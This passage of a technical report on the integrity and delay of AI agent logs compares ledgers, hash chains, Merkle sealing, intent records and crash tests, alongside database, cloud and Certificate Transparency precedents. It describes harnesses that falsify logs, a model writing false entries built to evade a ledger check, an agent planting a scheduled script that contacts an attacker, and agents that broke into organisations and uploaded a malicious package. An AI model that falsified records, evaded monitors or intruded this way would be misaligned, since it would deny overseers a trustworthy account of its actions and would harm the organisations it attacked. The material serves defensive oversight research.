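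Other effects occur after the harness has stopped logging. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which an agent installs a script that the system's scheduler runs every hour. A harness log can show the agent writing the script, but not the scheduler starting it later or the script then connecting to the attacker, because neither event passes through the harness.

AgentLoupe records from inside the operating system's kernel. It reads each request to the model before encryption and each reply after decryption, then labels the exchange and passes that label to the processes, files and connections that result from it. In the test, AgentLoupe recorded 165 entries for five exchanges with the model and linked the attacker's connection to the exchange that had produced the script. *AgentSight* (2025) describes an earlier tool that also watches network traffic and system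 calls from the kernel. But according to Bao and colleagues, that tool follows only the agent's own processes and their descendants, which do not include the scheduler.

AgentLoupe made three ordinary tasks take 4.5% to 8% longer. The evidence that it links actions correctly comes from two case studies, and its designers have not measured how often it attaches a label wrongly or misses a link.

### Twenty-eight false records with valid hash chains

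Dai and colleagues also ran the experiment Zhao cites, which used 28 planted omissions and false entries. They used five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) and 14 programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice with the model Claude Sonnet 5, for up to seven minutes per attempt and a total of 140 runs. They repeated all 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and did another 84 runs with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

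The hash-chain test added a chain to aider's log and then made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because aider computed the hashes from the falsified log.

A separate program kept a ledger that the harness could not write to. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. The harness could not avoid being recorded, since it has to call the model and act on the computer to do its work. Comparing aider's log with the ledger exposed all 28 falsehoods.

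Software splits the log into units, each of which is a piece of the agent's text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output, and compares the log with the ledger. It reports messages in the ledger that are missing from the log as omissions, and units of the log that are missing from the ledger as invented or altered. In one of the aider runs, the log ended with a statement that the tests had passed, but the ledger contained nothing after the model's actual reply.

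A harness legitimately writes some text of its own, such as error notices, so each log format needs a short list of exemptions based on where text appears in the log, not on its content. False entries in those places can go undetected. The comparison missed two pieces of invented text for this reason, one in a user prompt and one in a row describing an event.

The researchers then used a script to remove, rewrite or add one unit in each of several hundred finished logs.

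| Test | Changes found | Honest logs wrongly reported as containing false text |
|---|---|---|
| Aider writing falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | None |
| Claude runs, with the original log available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, one log at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions added later |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

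Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because a harness does not send the last tool output of a run back to the model, so the ledger's messages did not include it. The researchers fixed this by adding more exemptions, but they wrote some of them after reading the logs, so the single remaining false alarm is an optimistic figure. The GPT-5.5 test avoided that problem. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, the researchers also compared 199 honest logs with ledgers from different runs, and the software flagged every log.

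The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent refused the reply, prompted the model to send a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the refusal. It dropped calls this way, or because it rejected an argument, in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The refused calls never ran, so the log was not missing any actions, but an investigator could not tell from it that the agent had attempted them. Of 365 unaltered logs, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

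### What readers noticed

Reading a log carefully worked much less well than comparing it with a ledger. Three AI models and a panel of people examined the 115 altered logs from the Claude runs and their originals, without seeing the two versions side by side. Three people judged each log, and the majority view was the panel's verdict.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Original logs called altered |
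|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but only by also flagging two in five of the originals as altered. Claude was no better at detecting larger changes than smaller ones.

Omissions were especially hard to spot. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful, Claude doubted seven of the 14 logs that lacked a reply and five of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted eight of the 14 incomplete logs but also 11 of 14 faithful ones. Both models noticed invented sentences more often, Claude in all 14 cases and DeepSeek in 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence every time as the agent's own report.

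The logs were still useful for debugging. With the log and the final code changes, Claude identified the fault the agent had addressed in 91% of its runs, compared with 17% from the final code alone. But all three models overrated their evidence. The share of quotations they labelled as resting on more than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than a mechanical check supported.

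### What the outside ledger misses

Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the comparison rules and the ledger, and had it add false entries to the log that were designed to escape detection. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log succeeded. The software checked only that the ledger contained the sentence, not how many times. An investigator might accept a log entry for a second email when the agent had sent only one. A one-line fix that let each ledger message match only one log entry stopped the next 50 attempts, but it also flagged two of 21 honest logs from cline.

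Changes to the last tool output of a run can still go undetected. The ledger records the exit code of the process that produced the output, a number that usually indicates success or failure, but not the text. If a harness changed the list of files in a final deletion report, the exit code would be the same.

A harness can also give the model false results. The researchers built a version that changed a failing test result to a passing one before sending it to the model and the log, so the messages in both accounts agreed. The exit codes exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

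The company running the agent might rewrite the ledger. Comparing the ledger with the model provider's stored copies of the messages would reveal changes to the messages, but not to the list of processes and files. In the GPT-5.5 runs, all 708 copies matched the ledger exactly.

No agent in the GPT-5.5 runs sent an email or paid an invoice, because the test environment blocked every outside connection except the one to the model. Investigators of such actions would still need records from the mail server or the bank.

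### The unsealed end of a log

A hash chain has a weak point at its newest entry. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) generated a log of 10,000 events from a simulated agent, then edited or deleted an event at each of 10 positions, including the last two. The chain exposed the change at every position except event 10,000, because no later event contained that event's fingerprint.

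The 90% detection rate depends on which positions the experiment tested. A chain would catch a change to any of the first 9,999 events but not to the last, which may matter most after an incident.

Their recorder protects the end of the log by sealing events in batches of 100. For each batch, it builds a Merkle tree by computing a fingerprint for each event, then repeatedly combining fingerprints in pairs until only one, called the root, remains. Changing any event in the batch, including the last, changes the root. The recorder also combines each root with the one before it, so a missing batch leaves a visible break. With sealing, the test detected edits and deletions at all 10 positions.

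An intruder who controls the machine could change an event and compute a new root, so somebody has to keep the original root elsewhere. The recorder can publish it on a public blockchain, which also exposes an operator who shows different people different versions of a log. The recorder detected this in all 10 tests when it published the roots and in none when it didn't.

The test log's 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches of 100, so none were left unsealed. If the agent had stopped at event 10,050, the last 50 events would have been unsealed, and an intruder could have deleted them without breaking the chain. How long a batch takes to fill depends on how fast the agent works. The figures below assume one event per action, and the costs are estimates for a low-fee blockchain.

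| Events per batch | Time to fill at one event a second | Time to fill at 30 a minute | Cost of publishing roots for 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | About 33 minutes | $0.23 |

If a recorder seals events only after a set number have accumulated, and an agent finishes its work partway through a batch, the last events stay unsealed until the agent starts again. Also sealing events after a set time would prevent this, much as Mishra and Sekar's background program emptied the buffers of idle processor cores.

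The unsealed period is separate from W. An event may reach the disk within milliseconds but stay open to undetected tampering for several minutes. A published root can prove that an event existed, but nobody can use it to recover the event's contents if they are lost.

The full recorder took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain logging. About one event in 100 completed a batch, and sealing that batch took roughly 4 milliseconds, or 30 if the recorder also prepared the root for publication. For a single agent, these delays would be tiny compared with the time it spends waiting for a model. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The workload was simulated, but a small check with 38 events from real SWE-agent runs showed a similar pattern.

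Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the recorder's goals, so a sealed batch may lack actions that bypassed the recorder.

### Runtimes that record intent first

Sealing does not help if the harness crashes before it writes an entry. Several recent runtimes therefore save an intent record before each action, as databases do with write-ahead logging.

LogAct logs the model's proposed action before carrying it out. Separate programs can then vote on whether the action is safe, and another program records the decision. The runtime then carries out the action and logs the result. The log can be kept in memory, where a crash destroys it along with the record of intended actions, in a local database that survives a restart, or in remote storage that survives the loss of the machine. In one test, an agent wrote and ran a small program in about 30 seconds, most of it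 waiting for the model. This produced 80 kilobytes of log, 70 of which were the agent's standing instructions.

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe an Amazon runtime that logs every action it has to take before starting it. After a crash, the next process reads the log and resolves any actions the old one left open. They wrote the runtime in Lean, a language that can check mathematical proofs about a program, and proved that it starts each logged action once. They acknowledge that a crash between an action's effect and the record of its result can still leave it unclear whether the action happened.

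*Cordon* (Chen et al., 2026) presents a runtime that holds back irreversible effects until it has checked the whole task. This resembles Gray's rule of postponing real actions until a transaction commits, and it gives the runtime a chance to stop a sequence of steps that are acceptable individually but bad together.

Existing workflow software solves part of the problem by giving each step an identifier, but developers have to list the steps in advance. *Agent Mesh* (2026) points out that an agent decides on its actions as it runs. The paper's system prevented duplicate recovery actions, which its developers had listed, but the duplicate measured in the paper came from a type of action that nobody had listed.

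Some frameworks let developers choose when records are saved. LangChain's *Durability* lists three settings for LangGraph, its framework for building agents. With "sync", LangGraph saves the changes from each step before starting the next. If the model chooses a payment in one step and a tool makes it in the next, the saved choice works as an intent record. With "async", LangGraph saves while the next step is running, so the payment may go out before the choice is saved. With "exit", it saves only when the run ends or pauses for a person. According to LangChain, "exit" gives the best performance in long runs, but a run that crashes partway through can't be recovered.

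### Crash tests

Few published experiments kill an agent's harness between an action and its record. Xu ran the most direct one, with 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. In 170 trials on each system, a crash or a write error struck after an action had taken effect but before its final log entry. The full harness, which saved the intended action first and checked the target afterwards, ended with a final entry for every action, while a version without the action log had none.

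The full harness was much slower than the simplest one, but it still completed 42 actions a second on Linux and three on Windows. An agent taking 30 actions a minute needs only 0.5 a second. After a restart, the median recovery time was 0.28 seconds on Linux and 1.09 seconds on Windows.

Xu replayed 96 saved model replies, based on 24 invented cases, instead of running a live agent. The thousands of trials therefore repeat a small set of situations. The test database supported request identifiers and could report what it had done, which many real services cannot do.

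*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends killing the harness before, during and after a tool call, then restarting it and checking the log. In three such runs with the paper's own harness, killing the harness also ended the command the agent had started. But commands kept running after a user pressed Stop and after a timeout. A log can therefore list a call as interrupted even though its command later finishes.

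Crashes in everyday use leave similar uncertainty. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of whether agents can do AI research, saves each agent's transcript after every turn. Its developers had to handle transcripts that contained a tool call with no result because the run crashed before the tool finished.

Balakrishnan and colleagues stopped an agent that had taken too long to compute checksums for 2,000 folders. The log contained the script it was running but not how far it had got, so a second agent read the script, found the output file and counted 1,184 finished lines, then processed the remaining 816 folders. If the script had been sending emails, there might have been no such file, and the second agent would have needed the mail server's records to avoid sending some twice.

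These experiments show what happens after a chosen fault, not how often the fault occurs. In Li's results, the strongest models almost never duplicated an action when only the reply was lost, but did so in 74% of runs when the network delivered the request twice. The overall duplication rate therefore depends on how many of each fault the experimenter includes, and a company would have to know its own mix of faults to predict its rate.

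Xu stopped programs and simulated disk errors in software but did not cut the power, so a harness that passes these tests may still lose records in a power outage.

Planting faults also tests only for problems the experimenter thinks of. Dai and colleagues found SWE-agent's missing replies, which nobody had planted, only because they had also compared the ledger with unaltered logs.

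## Logging delays and losses in running software services

Running services provide evidence that experiments with planted faults cannot: published default settings, measurements of how late log records arrive, and accounts of records that arrived late or never arrived. Nobody designed these services for AI agents, but an agent's log can pass through the same databases and log collectors as any other program's.

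### Default delays in common software

Decisions were lost in Shaw's crash tests when PostgreSQL used asynchronous commit, a setting under which the database confirms a transaction before a background process writes its log entry to disk. The default interval between those writes is 200 milliseconds, according to postgresqlco.nf, a reference site for the database's settings. PostgreSQL gives the longest delay as three times the interval, or 600 milliseconds. According to a copy of the manual hosted by begriffs, the delay can be this long because the process favours writing whole pages when the database is busy. It could be longer still if the operating system on an overloaded machine fails to wake the process on time.

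Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, saves only occasional snapshots by default, so a crash can erase several minutes of changes. Administrators who want more protection can turn on an append-only file that records every change. By default, Redis flushes this file to disk once a second, and its manual warns that a disaster may erase a second of data. If the disk can't keep up, Redis may delay a write for up to another second, according to antirez's *Redis persistence demystified*. Redis' *Configure database persistence* accordingly puts the possible loss at one to two seconds.

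The manual page *auditd.conf(5)* describes a setting that makes the Linux audit daemon, auditd, ask the operating system to flush records to disk after a given number of records rather than seconds. By default, the flush happens in the background. Red Hat's *Configuring the audit Service* recommends setting the number to 100 to balance safety and speed. DISA's *Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026), a set of configuration rules for US defence systems, tells inspectors to check for the same number.

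A busy server writes 100 audit records in a fraction of a second, but a machine that produces one a minute takes an hour and 40 minutes. On such a quiet machine, Linux will probably save the records before they reach 100, because it normally writes data to disk after about 30 seconds. An investigator therefore can't work out from the limit of 100 alone how many seconds of records a power cut destroyed, and also needs to know how busy the machine was.

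Administrators also choose what auditd does when it cannot write to the disk, from ignoring the error to halting the computer. The "suspend" option stops auditd from writing records to the disk but leaves the daemon running, so a health check that tests only whether the process is running would report no fault.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting logs and other data from running programs. Under its *Logs SDK*, the standard batching component queues log records and sends a batch every second. The queue holds 2,048 records by default, and the program drops any that arrive when it is full. Each attempt to send a batch can take up to 30 seconds before it times out. If the receiving server stops responding, a program that produces more than about 70 records a second will overflow its queue during one attempt.

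The program also drops a batch once sending has failed. The component that sends batches handles any retries, and how long it keeps trying depends on which component the developer picked. The one-second interval therefore describes the loss when the program crashes, but an hour-long outage of the receiving server could lose most of an hour's records. The specification advises against making the application wait for its logs, so the design fails open, meaning the application keeps running even when logging fails.

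Even the count of dropped records may be lost if a program crashes. According to source code published by Materialize, the Rust version of OpenTelemetry keeps a running total and reports it at shutdown, a step that a crashing program never reaches.

Software does not always use the published default. The Python version of OpenTelemetry sent logs every five seconds by default, instead of every second, until the project accepted a correction in April 2026 (Manvi2402, 2026, *Fix BatchLogRecordProcessor default schedule_delay_millis to 1000ms per OTel spec*).

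OpenTelemetry also collects traces, which record each operation as a "span" with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* sets the default interval for sending spans at five seconds, and the program sends a span only after the operation has finished. If a developer represents each of an agent's tool calls as one span and the machine crashes ten minutes into a long call, the trace will contain nothing about that call, although it may already have deleted files or sent emails. An intent record would have shown what the agent was attempting. Developers can also configure tracing to keep only a sample of operations, such as one in ten, which reduces coverage no matter how quickly spans are sent.

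| Software and setting | When a record leaves temporary memory | What a crash can erase |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, normal setting | Before the database confirms the transaction | No confirmed transactions |
| PostgreSQL, asynchronous commit | Up to 0.6 seconds after confirmation | Transactions confirmed in that time |
| Redis, append-only file | Every second | One to two seconds of changes |
| auditd, recommended setting | After about 100 records | In a power cut, roughly the last 100 records |
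| OpenTelemetry logs | Every second | About a second of records, or a full queue of 2,048 if sending has stalled |
| OpenTelemetry traces | Every five seconds, once an operation ends | About five seconds of finished operations and every unfinished one |
| AWS CloudTrail | About five minutes on average until delivery | Nothing AWS has received, if only the customer's machine crashes |

### How late a cloud audit log arrives

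CloudTrail is the audit log of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider. It records requests made in a customer's account, such as requests to start a server or change a password. Because AWS writes the log, it is an independent record of what an agent does in the account, as long as the agent doesn't have permission to turn it off.

AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delivery time of about five minutes and states that this is not guaranteed. If AWS cannot reach the customer's storage, it keeps trying to deliver the logs for 30 days. Because the records usually arrive eventually, the delay matters mostly to someone who wants to stop an action.

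Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured how long after each event its log file appeared in storage, using a week of CloudTrail events from the accounts of Tracebit, a security company. The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of events arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes. The slowest took more than 16 hours, and Cox found nothing unusual about the events that arrived hours late.

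In a region (a group of data centres) where the company did very little, nearly every event took five minutes to arrive. According to Cox, the first event starts a five-minute timer, and AWS delivers it together with any later events when the timer ends. Events spread evenly over five minutes wait two and a half on average, which matches the overall figure. In a quiet region, most events are the first in their batch and wait the full time. Mishra and Sekar found the same pattern in eAudit, which was slowest on an idle machine. Cox adds that a rarely used region would suit an intruder who wanted to stay unnoticed for as long as possible.

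These measurements cover only events that eventually arrived in one company's accounts in 2023, so they don't show how many never arrived. They also don't include any large outage. In August 2022, AWS warned customers in one region of delays of up to four hours, according to IsDown's *CloudTrail event delivery delays* (2022), a copy of the status notice.

Some actions never reach the log. By default, CloudTrail records management events, such as creating a server, but not data events, according to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*. AWS's *Logging and Events* lists deleting a stored file among the data events. Unless someone had changed the settings, an agent could therefore empty a company's storage one file at a time without CloudTrail recording any of the deletions. Customers can turn on separate access logs for their storage, but AWS delivers those only on a "best effort" basis.

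### Certificate Transparency's signed promise

The services above publish a typical delay or a default, but Certificate Transparency log operators commit to a maximum delay, and outsiders check whether they meet it.

A website's certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and if one issues a certificate to the wrong person, that person may be able to impersonate the site. To expose such mistakes, certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs, where site owners can look for certificates they didn't request.

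In the original 2013 design of Certificate Transparency, the log operator immediately answers each submission with a signed receipt, promising to add the certificate to the public log within the maximum merge delay, usually 24 hours (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). This meant certificate authorities didn't have to wait for the log. Apple, whose devices rely on these logs, requires operators to state a maximum of 24 hours or less and to meet it.

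Anyone who has a certificate and its receipt can look for the entry in the log after 24 hours. If the entry is missing, the operator's signature on the receipt proves that the operator accepted the certificate. Most agent harnesses issue no such receipts, so when a harness drops an entry, outsiders have no document to prove it.

Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* asks log operators to accept certificates from a special Google test authority so that Google can monitor the merge delay itself. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) says that Google's monitoring system checks in near real time whether certificates have appeared in the logs, and that the security engineers on duty aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

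On 9 January 2024, this monitoring found that Mammoth 2024 H1, a log run by Sectigo, had missed the deadline for several certificates, two of which had not appeared at all. Ibarra Lopez (2024) reports in *Announcing the retirement of Sectigo Mammoth 2024 H1 Log* that the log's database had become corrupted after disk space problems. Two days after the discovery, Sectigo confirmed that it could not recover the log, and Chrome retired it effective 29 January.

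In a reply to the announcement, Matt Palmer pointed out that any number of other entries might also be missing, with no way to identify or count them. A receipt exposes a missing entry only if somebody checks that receipt. Websites kept working, though, because certificates carry receipts from more than one log. According to Ayer's *How CT Logs Fail*, a certificate valid for 180 days needs two.

Overload is a recurring cause of such failures. In October 2024, another Sectigo log was publishing entries about 28 hours after accepting them. An outside monitor noticed the problem about 18 hours before *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation* (Ayer, 2024) reported it. The same log exceeded its delay limit again in March 2025, according to *Sabre2025h1 MMD violations* (Katerbarg, 2025). *TrustAsia CT2025A and CT2025B MMD Violations* (Yang, 2025) describes how a surge of submissions that July left two TrustAsia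 logs with a backlog lasting days. In each case, the operator kept signing receipts for certificates faster than the log could add them.

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of which ended the log. Logs survived all five failures in which the operator published entries late, but none of the six in which the operator never published an entry it had signed for. Ayer traces six of the 23 failures to signing entries before publishing them, and suspects the same cause in four more.

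Newer "static" logs avoid this problem by adding each submission to the log, in a batch with others, before returning a receipt. Aas, who works at Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, says this slightly increases waiting time. Chrome accepts these logs only if their stated maximum delay is one minute or less. When a static log slows down, certificate authorities have to wait, so the log cannot build up a backlog of receipts for entries it has not added. In effect, these operators replaced bounded-delay logging with synchronous logging, after a decade in which logs under load had repeatedly exceeded the maximum delay. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its old logs in February 2026.

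Whether a log entry counts as late depends on when the clock starts. *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* (Ayer, May 2026) described entries whose timestamps implied late publication. The operator replied that it had never returned receipts for them. Chrome's rule applies only to certificates with an issued receipt, so whether the operator had broken it depended on what had happened to those receipts. A rule for agent logs would leave a similar loophole if it started the clock when the harness wrote an entry instead of when the agent acted.

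### Microsoft's missing security logs

In September 2024, Microsoft lost some of the security logs that its cloud customers use to detect break-ins. The gaps were mainly between 2 and 19 September and affected several products, including Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which searches logs for signs of attack.

Microsoft's post-incident review traced the loss to the programs that collect log data on its servers and upload it to a central system. Engineers had changed the logging service to fix a problem with one of its limits. After the change, some of these programs received instructions in quick succession to switch upload addresses while an upload was still under way. Parts of each affected program then waited for one another indefinitely (a deadlock), and uploading gradually stopped.

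The rest of the program kept working, collecting records and saving them in a cache on the local disk. Restarting the program cleared the deadlock and sent the cached records on. But the cache had a fixed size, and where it filled up before a restart, the program overwrote the oldest records with new ones. Microsoft could not recover the overwritten records.

These records reached a disk promptly, so W was short throughout if measured only to the first disk write. They could survive a crash or a power cut, but not an upload fault that lasted long enough to fill the cache. If a cache holds *C* records and a machine produces *r* a minute, an operator has *C*/*r* minutes to notice the fault before the oldest records start to disappear. The busiest machines therefore lose records first.

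Microsoft released the change in stages as a precaution but still took several days to detect the problem. All customer-facing services stayed up, so customers had nothing they would ordinarily complain about, which helps explain the delay. A partly missing log also looks much like a log from a quiet week. Google's test certificates address this difficulty. An operator who regularly performs a harmless action and checks that its entry arrives will learn of a stalled upload without having to guess how many entries a normal day produces.

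Microsoft found no connection between the logging gap and a security breach of its own, and it notified affected customers. But a customer investigating a suspicious sign-in from those weeks could no longer treat a missing log entry as evidence that nothing had happened.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading is the closest precedent for an agent that takes many irreversible actions a minute. Trading programs act far faster than people can follow, and a firm can rarely take back a completed trade.

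On 1 August 2012, a fault at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the fault in a 2013 order against the firm. Knight's router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the markets, ran on eight servers. Before a new trading scheme opened that day, a technician installed new code on seven of the servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

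The new code reused a marker that had once switched on an old function, Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it. The function sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. When orders carrying the marker reached the eighth server, Power Peg started and kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

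The first warnings were automatic emails that an internal system at Knight began sending at about 8:01 a.m. They mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff had received 97 of them by 9:30, when regular trading began. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff did not generally read them as they came in. The emails were accurate and named the faulty function, but they did not reduce the loss.

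After trading opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the markets. Those produced over four million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and about $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold.

Senior staff at Knight almost immediately saw large positions building up. But the tool they were watching showed positions only after trades had taken place, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits that applied. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures that morning were inaccurate. The account holding the positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. Orders were therefore not blocked when the positions passed the limit, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount.

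While looking for the cause, Knight's engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Incoming orders then started the old function on those servers too.

A faster audit log would have helped only if it had changed what people did, and the engineers' mistaken repair suggests they did not yet understand the data they had. Losses averaged over $10 million a minute, so even a correct diagnosis would have been expensive if it had taken five minutes. A working limit in the router could have stopped the orders almost immediately, whether or not anyone knew about Power Peg.

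### Limits before each order, records the next day

US securities rules divide the work in much the same way. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach a market. The checks must block orders that would put the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The SEC found that Knight had broken this rule, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the agency brought under the rule.

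The full record may arrive long after the trades it covers. In July 2012, three weeks before Knight's failure, the SEC approved a rule creating the consolidated audit trail, a central database of orders and trades in US stocks and options. Brokers and exchanges have until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report. The SEC had originally proposed real-time reporting but dropped it after firms objected to the cost. An order placed when the market opens at 9:30 a.m. can therefore go unreported for 22 and a half hours, 30 times as long as Knight's failure lasted.

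That delay applies only to delivery. Firms must record each event as it happens, with a timestamp in milliseconds or finer, and brokers must generally keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. This lets investigators put events at different firms in order, which Three Mile Island's investigators struggled to do because the clocks there were a minute apart. If a firm loses its records overnight, traces remain elsewhere, because a broker and an exchange must both report any order the broker sends to the exchange.

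A day's delay does little harm here because the automatic protection does not use the log, as is also the case at a nuclear plant. The broker's check stops a bad order, and the regulator uses the audit trail to reconstruct events afterwards.

An operator of AI agents could copy the easier part of this arrangement, the late record, without building the check that makes it tolerable. Some checks carry over easily, such as caps on an agent's hourly spending, the number of emails it may send or repeated identical requests. Almost any such cap would have caught the millions of orders that Knight's router sent to the markets, but it would not catch a single email disclosing confidential data. Many agent actions also involve no second party with a duty to report them. A stock order goes to an exchange, but the deletion of a file on the operator's own server may be recorded only in the operator's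 log.

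## How fast deployed agents act and what their incidents left on record

How much a logging delay matters depends on how quickly an agent acts, how long it runs unsupervised, and how many of its actions are irreversible. Anthropic has published some of these figures. Incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 add evidence on how long an agent's records can go unread.

### How long agents run

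Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn ran from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by a user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users doubled in the following weeks and newcomers gave the tool different work.

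These were interactive sessions, so a person could step in. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. New users let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to monitoring the work. A user who only monitors may learn of a deletion after it happens, from whatever the software displays or logs, instead of having the chance to refuse it.

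In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no person taking part between actions.

### How fast they issue calls

For its study of autonomy, Anthropic also examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. The sample can't show how fast any one agent works, because Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same session.

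In one of the security exercises, the model Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in a single run. That is roughly three actions a minute if the run took 10 hours, or one a minute if it took 34. The model wrote out its reasoning between actions and dealt with slow outside services, so an agent with simpler work might be faster.

An agent that acts 30 times a minute, or once every two seconds, is working at 10 to 30 times the rate in that run. But 10 to 30 agents acting at the run's rate would together add 30 entries a minute to a shared log, and developers sometimes run far more agents than that. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's security tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated their behaviour. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that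 OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. At one action a minute each, 700 agents would add 700 entries a minute to a shared log.

Investigators recovered far fewer actions than that. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over five days, with a peak of 7,677 on 11 July. That day's total averages about five actions a minute across all 700 agents, or 11 per agent for the day. Either most agents contributed little to the intrusion itself, or the reconstruction contains only part of what they did.

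These figures come from tests at two AI companies. They don't show how many agents an ordinary business runs at once.

### Effects without further calls

An agent that issues few calls can still produce many effects. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a run in which a model scanned about 9,000 outside targets. Spread evenly over 10 to 34 hours, the scan would have covered 4 to 15 targets a minute, but scanning scripts usually work in bursts, as fast as the computer and network allow. The script at Meta that computed checksums for 816 folders processed more than 2,000 a second.

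Other effects occur on machines the agent never contacts. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. A log of tool calls would record the upload, but it would record the installations only if information about them reached the agent.

Many calls, however, achieve nothing. Mythos 5 spent most of its 1,881 actions trying to upload the package, including failed attempts to register email accounts and find a phone number. Counting failed attempts as well as completed effects would therefore raise λ considerably.

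### What share is irreversible

Anthropic's study classed 0.8% of the sampled calls, about 8,000, as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call using its context, including the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point. It also classified 80% of calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as involving a person in some way.

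Anthropic checked these judgments against internal data where it could, but privacy restrictions prevented its staff from reading the sampled calls. The checks showed that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The share of calls with no human involvement is therefore probably higher than 27%.

Claude labelled only 0.8% of calls as irreversible, so even rare labelling mistakes could change that share considerably. If Claude wrongly labelled one reversible call in 200 as irreversible, those errors would account for 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points. If it instead missed half of the irreversible calls and made no other mistakes, the true share would be 1.6%. Claude also saw only the text, so it could not tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test, or whether a deletion could be reversed from a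 backup that the conversation never mentioned.

The 0.8% is a share of calls, so a script that deletes 1,000 files counts once. Agents that make many calls also count for more in the sample. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file repeatedly. An agent that answers customers' emails might send one with every fifth call, which is 25 times the average share.

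If the average did apply, an agent making two calls a minute would take an irreversible action about once an hour, and one making 30 a minute about every four minutes. The data, from late 2025 and early 2026, covers only Anthropic's models. Anthropic expected risky and highly autonomous uses to become more common, so the share of irreversible actions may have risen since.

Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 and reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That figure measures how much people use Claude Code, not how fast the agent acts or what share of its actions are irreversible.

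### When somebody noticed

In the incidents below, the developers had saved transcripts of their agents' work. The delays arose mostly because nobody had read the relevant ones or understood their importance.

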